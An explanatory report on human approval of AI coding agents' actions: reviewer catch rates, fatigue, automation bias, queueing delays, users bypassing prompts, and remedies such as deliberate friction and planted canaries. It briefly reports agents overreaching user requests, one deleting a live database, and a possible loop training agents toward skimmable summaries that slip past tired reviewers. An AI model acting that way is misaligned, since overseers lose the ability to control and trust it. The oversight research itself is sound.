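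Asking people how they approve actions is more informative. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

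Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

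The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and cannot separate cause from effect, so it does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it suggests that warning people about the risks will not be enough to make them read.

Some approvals may not reflect what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue, so designers should not treat them as a stable preference. A product could wrongly infer from 40 tired clicks that its user is happy to approve deletions.

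### Rare dangers and repeated requests

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in medical imaging and baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not eliminate the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

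In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew in advance what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

The effect comes partly from a sensible habit. When nearly every answer is "no", people who answer "no" quickly are nearly always right, so they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they say "yes". At an approval gate, the habitual answer is "Continue". Dangerous actions may also be much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If 1 agent action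 in 10,000 is dangerous, dangerous actions are at least 30 times rarer than those cancers. The comparison is imperfect because a tumor can be hard to see even when someone looks straight at it, while some dangerous commands are obvious to anyone who reads them.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping and colleagues show that if three people are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* when *p* is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous actions would catch only about 5% by majority vote. If any one of them could block an action, they would catch about 35%, but they would also block more harmless actions.

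Approval fatigue makes reviewers less likely to catch dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer 5 requests a day and another that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is primed to click "Approve", so a malicious action late in the day is more likely to get through, even though that system seems more cautious. The example is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the testers' drop from 17% to 5%.

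A small laboratory study suggests that attention can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the checks missed. The programmers noticed and fixed these missed errors in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

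The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, especially since some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Seeing a failure seems to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly.

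The programmers also usually didn't realize when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect got through, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore can't find out how well its reviewers catch defects by asking them.

Reading an approval prompt carefully isn't always enough to catch a dangerous action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

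People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer's catch rate on borderline actions therefore depends partly on who decided which actions were dangerous. This matters less for Anthropic's experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands.

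### Automation bias and Bainbridge's irony

An approval prompt invites automation bias because it is also a recommendation to run the command, and the reviewer knows that the agent is usually right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own. Approval gates almost always show the agent's decision first.

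In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then leave the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A person who rarely does the job gets out of practice and loses track of what the system is doing. Better automation makes this worse, because the person steps in less often and is less prepared when they have to.

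For example, a developer who types database commands every day may notice at once that a command will erase a whole table instead of one row, but may miss the same mistake after two years of approving an agent's commands. Their catch rate would then have fallen even if they read every prompt carefully.

Some evidence suggests that skill matters to oversight. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, respectively, but the pattern suggests that reviewers need to know the underlying work and that practice at supervising agents is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

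The evidence that supervising agents erodes this skill is weaker. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on declining skills and critical thinking among heavy AI users, but theirs is a position paper and does not follow reviewers over time. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its testers got worse within a single session, which is too fast for a loss of skill and looks more like fatigue or habit.

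### Earlier studies of people working with AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 applications for a software job and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's numeracy.

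Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 100%, about 85%, or about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. They did the first 4 applications without AI and practiced with it on the next 8. Only the last 32 counted. Dell'Acqua also left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

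Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They also made slightly worse judgments, but this difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in whether their decisions were right could have been due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets Dell'Acqua's results differently. He estimates from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. If the recruiters with the stronger AI had stopped paying attention and copied its advice, they would have been right about 85% of the time. They lost more than 10 percentage points by overruling good advice. Collins concludes that people should be taken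 out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate, because the descriptions of the two AIs differed by only a few words and the key result was barely significant.

Collins's argument is stronger. The experiment is decent evidence that people put in less effort when they work with a better AI, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. It supports a different criticism of human review, that people often intervene in the wrong places.

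A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper compares the three using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

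People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average.

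These findings apply less directly to approval gates because, in nearly all of the experiments, the person had the final say and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer at an approval gate can only allow an action or stop it. If an automated reviewer checks actions first, a careless person reviewing them afterward cannot let through anything it blocked, but can still stop harmless actions and give everyone else a false sense of security. The findings apply more directly when a company is choosing between a person and an automated reviewer, or lets a person overrule the automated one.

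### When human review did better

Human reviewers sometimes do better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

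They also approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. A second group was asked to approve only the 10 actions that a model had picked out as needing a decision, which included all 7 cases of overreach, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. So cutting the number of requests almost by half did not obviously make people more careful, at least in a session this short.

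Several features of Yan's study probably helped participants catch overreach. Overreach was common, making up 39% of the actions, and the study took only about 11 minutes on average. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and participants had just answered questions about similar actions. It is hard to tell which of these features mattered most.

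The catch rate also depended on whether people minded the action. Of the 34 approvers, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Excluding the airport call raises the group's catch rate to about 68%. In some of the misses, the user may have seen what the agent was about to do and been happy with it, which it would be harsh to count as a failure of oversight.

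The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first half and 51.4% in the second. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, which may have taught them to look harder, although practice could also explain the improvement.

People clearly improved accuracy in one study of medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. The professionals and the AI systems made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out.

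A human reviewer who is less accurate than a model overall can still be worth including if they catch cases the model misses. Anthropic's testers mostly did not catch such cases, but they were reviewing commands for a project they had no stake in. A project's owner may know things that neither the testers nor the model could, such as that a folder marked "old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts.

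### What a catch rate means over a year

Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 approval requests a year, or 200 on each of 250 working days, and 5 of them are dangerous. A company's true rate could be much higher or lower. The number of dangerous requests a reviewer stops will average 5 times their catch rate. The last column assumes that each dangerous request has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others.

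| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped per year | Dangerous actions missed per year | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 | Over 99% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 | Over 99% |
| Yan's approvers | 59.6% | 2.98 | 2.02 | 92% |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 | 44% |

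At the testers' overall rate, the company would stop 0.68 of the five dangerous actions in an average year, and in nearly half of all years it would stop none. The automated reviewer would stop 4.45, but there would still be a 44% chance that at least one got through. That is not good enough if one dangerous action could ruin the company. A reviewer would need a catch rate of about 99% to have a 95% chance of stopping all five, and neither the people nor the model came close to that rate in these studies.

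The calculation should also include false blocks. Almost all of the 50,000 requests are harmless, so each percentage point in the false block rate adds about 500 refusals of harmless actions a year. Yan's approvers refused about 6% of the actions their task required. At that rate, the company's reviewers would refuse nearly 3,000 harmless requests a year to stop three dangerous ones.

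## What approval costs and how people avoid it

Even a reviewer who never refuses a harmless request makes the agent wait for an answer. There is good evidence that approval can slow software teams down. There is much less evidence that it holds back innovation in general, though some critics of mandatory approval claim that these delays will stop innovation.

### How waiting time grows

Suppose a reviewer can handle *m* requests an hour and agents send *r* an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from when an agent sends a request until the reviewer answers is 1/(*m* − *r*) hours. A reviewer who averages a minute per request has *m* = 60.

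| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to clear a request | Average number of uncleared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Raising requests from 54 to 59 an hour adds only 9% to the reviewer's work, but each request takes six times as long to clear. A reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after a burst of requests.

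The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who handles requests in order, never takes a break, and has been working long enough for the averages to settle.

Real approval gates differ from this in several ways. An agent waiting for an answer often can't send another request, so a developer with three agents may never have more than three requests waiting. The queue stays short, but the agents sit idle. Reviewers also go home, so a request sent at 11 p.m. may wait nine hours even if nothing else is in the queue. And waits add up when each step depends on the last. Twenty approvals in a row at 10 minutes each take more than three hours, although the reviewer spends only about 20 minutes on them.

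A company can add reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that a queue with *k* reviewers is stable only if requests arrive at a rate below *k* × *m* an hour, where *m* is the number each reviewer can handle in an hour. At 59 requests an hour, a second reviewer would cut the mean time to a decision from an hour to about 80 seconds. But if a single reviewer spent 30 seconds on each request instead of a minute, the mean would fall to about 59 seconds, at no extra cost to the company.

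A long queue therefore gives reviewers a reason to read less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI's work, estimates the chance of an error, and decides whether to check it properly. When the queue is long, each minute of checking holds up more work, so the reviewer checks only the more suspicious items. The result is theoretical, but it means a company can't judge its approval process by waiting times alone, since reviewers who work quickly and reviewers who have stopped reading can both keep the queue short.

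### Speed and failures in software teams

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters of Claude Code who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues usually review before adding them.

These customers chose auto mode themselves, so removing approval prompts may not have caused the difference. If the teams that chose it were already shipping 50 pull requests a week while other teams shipped 40, the gap would be 25% even if auto mode had no effect. Teams may also choose it because their work is easy to hand to an agent. A better test would randomly assign similar teams to each mode and count bugs as well as pull requests.

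Auto mode also doesn't remove people from the process entirely. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. An engineer no longer approves each command, but somebody still has to review the pull requests.

Many companies require someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, to approve ordinary software changes before they go live. DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google, found in 2019 that this slowed delivery and found no evidence that it made changes less likely to fail (*Streamlining change approval*).

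The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had already concluded that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Teams with external approval released changes less often, took longer to get them out, and took longer to recover from failures.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release. If a team makes 10 changes a day and the board meets once every five working days, the board gets 50 changes at once. It can't examine them all closely, and if the release breaks something, engineers have 50 possible causes to search through. The same could happen if users respond to slow approvals by having agents put more actions into each request.

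These findings are correlations from surveys, so they may understate what approval achieves. A company may add an approval board because it has many outages. The board could then prevent some failures and still leave the company with an average failure rate.

DORA still favors human approval, but by a colleague on the same team and supported by automated tests. So the research is evidence against approval by people far from the work, and is less relevant to a developer who approves their own agent's commands. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, companies that required approval only for high-risk changes did not perform significantly better or worse.

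### Code review as a bottleneck

AI has put more pressure on human reviewers since that research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its engineers adopted AI under a mandate. Pull requests soon outpaced the available reviewers, and changes took longer to complete. Pull requests written with AI waited longer for review than others by the same author in the same month, even after the researchers adjusted for size.

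The company responded by reducing the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, which weakens the case for human review. But they looked at signs such as how often engineers later reversed or fixed a change, and they call this evidence suggestive. It might not capture a rare but disastrous mistake.

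*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, a company that sells tools to software teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and the average pull request grew by 154%. Their companies as a whole did not measurably deliver software faster or more reliably.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports more recent figures from the testing company CircleCI. Between the first quarter of 2026 and August, daily activity rose by 40% on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, but by only 17% on the main version of the code. Changes take longer when a team starts more work without finishing it faster. If a team finishes 10 changes a week, the average change takes two weeks with 20 in progress and four weeks with 40.

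Human review is probably only part of the reason. CircleCI's figures don't separate time spent waiting for a person from time spent on tests or repairs, and its fastest teams did get more work into the main version. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analyze comments from 1,110 Google software engineers and find that engineers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. Some of that checking would be necessary even if no rule required it.

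Review may not be a bottleneck everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, the median pull request from an agent merged faster than the median one from a person in every month it covered. Agents may get simpler tasks, though, or people may review their work less thoroughly. Public projects also differ from companies, where slow reviews seem to be a common complaint. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey in which teams using AI said the volume of changes slowed reviews.

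Giving reviewers AI tools may not be enough to help them keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company, and those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### How people get around approval

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing allow-rule, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking.

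A narrow allow-rule can be sensible, such as one that lets an agent run a project's tests. But many users have written a rule that allows any command starting with "python". This permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or upload them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules that allow every shell command and another 43% have broad rules like the Python one. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with allow-rules, but broad rules are common either way.

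Some people who bypass the prompts may be working in a sandbox, where the agent can do little damage, but others are tired of answering them. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users accepted this risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how much more dangerous it is to skip approval, because users who did so without trouble had no incident to report.

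An approval gate protects less when people avoid it, even if those who still use it are careful. If users bypass the gate for a share *b* of dangerous actions and reviewers catch a share *c* of the rest, the overall catch rate is *c*(1 − *b*). For example, if a quarter of dangerous actions bypass the gate and reviewers catch 60% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 45%.

A stricter approval gate can protect people less if it annoys users into bypassing it. Suppose two gates each catch 60% of the dangerous actions that reach them. The first asks about every action, but users bypass it for half of the dangerous ones, so it stops 30% of them. The second asks about fewer actions and covers only 80% of the dangerous ones, but users bypass it for just 10% of those, so it stops about 43%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company should count bypassed actions when it measures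 how well its approval gates work.

An employer can forbid bypassing the approval prompts, and Anthropic lets administrators set the permission mode for a whole organization. But users who can't turn the prompts off may click through them instead, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's website began showing incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was partly responsible. Three days later, shoppers lost access to checkout, prices and account information for six hours. NDTV says Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that outage.

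The Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, which Amazon denied (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). The newspaper also reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before engineers met to discuss the incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

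In a memo, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, announced temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 critical systems. Engineers working on these systems had to follow automated reliability rules, document each change in an internal tool, and get two people to review it.

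Amazon disputed much of the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The reported reset covers changes to critical systems no matter who or what wrote the code, while Amazon's denial concerns rules for engineers who use AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's statement that junior engineers do not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Amazon may well have tightened approval for its most important systems without a special rule for AI, and the sign-off rule is not an established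 fact.

The outages don't clearly support either side of the debate. According to NDTV, the 5 March outage followed a change that someone had put into production without the formal documentation and approval process. Defenders of approval can say that skipping it did harm, though nobody knows whether a reviewer would have caught the problem. In the wiki case, the engineer read the AI's advice and chose to follow it, so a person was already in the loop. A second reviewer relying on the same outdated wiki might have agreed.

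DORA warns that companies often respond to outages by adding approvals, which tends to make things worse by causing delays and larger releases. Amazon's reported measures avoid part of that problem because they were temporary, covered only critical systems and included automated checks. The reports don't cover how much the measures slowed engineers or whether they prevented any outages.

### The red-flag comparison

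Critics sometimes compare mandatory approval to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, often called the Red Flag Act. The law required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle to warn other road users. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, argues that requiring a person to check every AI decision before it takes effect will hold AI to human speed, just as the law held vehicles to walking pace.

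The comparison is fair about speed. A faster agent is of little use if it spends most of its time waiting, just as a faster engine was of little use behind a person on foot. Waiting for approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. A 10-minute approval accounts for a sixth of the total time when the agent needs 50 minutes for a task, and half when it needs 10.

The comparison is less fair in other respects. The person with the flag warned people about the vehicle but did not judge whether the driver was making a mistake. A reviewer can stop a payment to the wrong recipient, which is more valuable than a warning if done well. The 1865 law also bound everyone, whereas none of the main AI laws requires approval of every action, and a company can change its own approval gates if it finds them too slow.

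Palmer accepts that the formal requirements cover only a narrow class of significant decisions, but says the expectation of a human checkpoint spreads into procurement standards and internal policies. That seems plausible, since a supplier that wants a contract has to meet the customer's demands even if no law imposes them.

The slogan also oversimplifies the history. In 1865 the vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines, and practical gasoline cars appeared only in the 1880s. Parliament dropped the nationwide flag requirement in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. It exempted light vehicles from that rule in 1896. Many people blame these laws for Britain's late start in making cars, but it is hard to separate their effects from those of good railways and cheap horse transport.

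Palmer would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. He thinks the right control for these is still a person who can hear that individual and change the outcome. Elsewhere he prefers testing before release, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. He compares these to brakes, which let a car go faster safely.

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, takes a stricter view. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, it says human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if a person can seek a remedy only after the decision has affected them. The two positions differ mainly over harm that someone can correct later. A bank can reverse a mistaken refusal of credit the next day, but the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy.

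### What failures cost

Defenders of approval reply that accidents waste time too. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes what happened when Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

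Fixing smaller errors can also use up the time that AI saves. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior engineers. Today's models make different mistakes than mid-2025 models did, so these shares may be quite different now.

A rough calculation shows when approval is worth its cost. Let *w* be the cost of handling one request and *H* the average harm from a dangerous action, with *d* and *c* again standing for the share of dangerous requests and the catch rate. Approval pays for itself if:

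*d* × *c* × *H* > *w*

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes a minute per request, so *w* is $1. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 60% of those, approval is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would do more than about $16,700 of harm. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold is about $73,500. Counting the costs of idle agents and wrongly blocked actions would raise both thresholds.

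A mistaken edit to a draft report would fall far below both thresholds, while an outage that lost Amazon millions of orders would far exceed them. The calculation also leaves out trust. A customer who loses years of photographs to an agent may never use one again, and may persuade friends not to try one.

### From slower software to slower innovation

The evidence on delay extends beyond single firms. DORA surveyed many organizations, and Faros AI and CircleCI collected data from large numbers of teams. But these studies measure how quickly teams deliver software and how often it fails, not how much they innovate. A team can double its pull requests without inventing anything, and an approval queue can delay spelling corrections as well as new products. To show that approval freezes innovation broadly, researchers would need to compare similar firms or industries with different approval rules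 and count outcomes such as new products, discoveries or successful start-ups.

The claim is most plausible for research that depends on many small experiments. If an agent could run 500 of them overnight but a person must spend a minute approving each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. The researcher may run only the 20 that look most promising, and software delivery statistics would not record the findings lost by skipping the other 480.

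## Making human review work better

Low catch rates and long waits may mean that people are poor reviewers, or that companies ask for their approval badly. Some researchers take the second view and want companies to fix the approval process before they think about removing it.

### How supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for improving human review. They argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent's user has to supervise it while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets out of practice at the underlying work, as Bainbridge warned.

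Training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how rarely users reject their actions. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer may count that as a success. Training would then favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intended it, and later reviewers would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots, whose users tend to prefer flattering answers.

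### What developers could change

Their first remedy for developers is deliberate friction, which makes the reviewer think before approving. For example, before showing an agent's proposed refund, the product could ask the employee what amount they would give. An employee who has just written "$40" is likely to notice if the agent proposes $400. For high-stakes decisions, the product could also ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, or offer several courses of action instead of one to accept or refuse.

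Friction has experimental support, although not from studies of approval gates. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it reduced their reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Annoyed users can turn off an agent's approval requests, so developers should probably save friction for a few important actions.

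The second remedy is an interface that restores situation awareness, the reviewer's understanding of what the system is doing and why. A reviewer who returns to an agent after an hour may be unable to judge its next command in isolation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Software can first check facts that need no judgment, such as whether an email address belongs to a colleague. Reviewing changes in batches works best when the agent can hold them back or undo them, because it is too late to review 20 emails after they have been sent. The batches also have to be small enough to read.

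### What employers could change

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to train reviewers to recognize likely errors and notice when their own attention is slipping. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers should not benefit personally from approving an action or have to meet targets that reward volume.

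An older experiment supports giving people some of the work back. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people in a flight simulator watch an automated engine monitor while they did other tasks. The participants were poor at noticing when the automation failed, but after monitoring the engine by hand for 10 minutes, they noticed significantly more of the automation's later failures. A developer who occasionally writes database commands by hand might benefit in the same way, though coding is very different from monitoring an engine.

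Employers could also plant known errors, or canaries, among real requests. If an employer added 2 canaries to each reviewer's 200 daily requests, it would have 40 results per reviewer after 20 working days. That is enough to tell a catch rate of 15% from one of 60%, but not 55% from 60%. Canaries might also keep reviewers alert by making dangerous requests less rare.

Other warning signs include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues add measures of whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

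They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also game the measures, for example by leaving a prompt open without reading it when their employer tracks review time.

Most of these remedies require an employer to implement them. A person who uses Muse or Dots at home has nobody to take turns reviewing with, and always reviews actions that they themselves benefit from.

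### Objections to the repair program

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This may be too pessimistic. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more defects after they saw their earlier results, so people may adapt if they get feedback on what they missed, which an ordinary approval gate doesn't provide.

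Others think better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Explanations also don't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the work.

A third objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models. They add that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention.

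The paper does not address cost, which may be the hardest objection. A company could pay to train, rotate and rest its reviewers and still have a catch rate below the 89% of Anthropic's automated reviewer.

### Approving a plan

A reviewer can also judge a whole course of action at once. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that first writes a plan covering its goal, the files it will change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result. The user then approves the plan or asks for a revision. Claude Code and Codex have similar plan modes.

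Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they scrutinize plans more. They probably do, but the gap exaggerates the difference in scrutiny because one bad step is enough reason to reject a whole plan. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 steps, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans without reading any step more carefully.

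Neither figure is a catch rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans or requests were dangerous.

Reviewers can rubber-stamp plans too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result.

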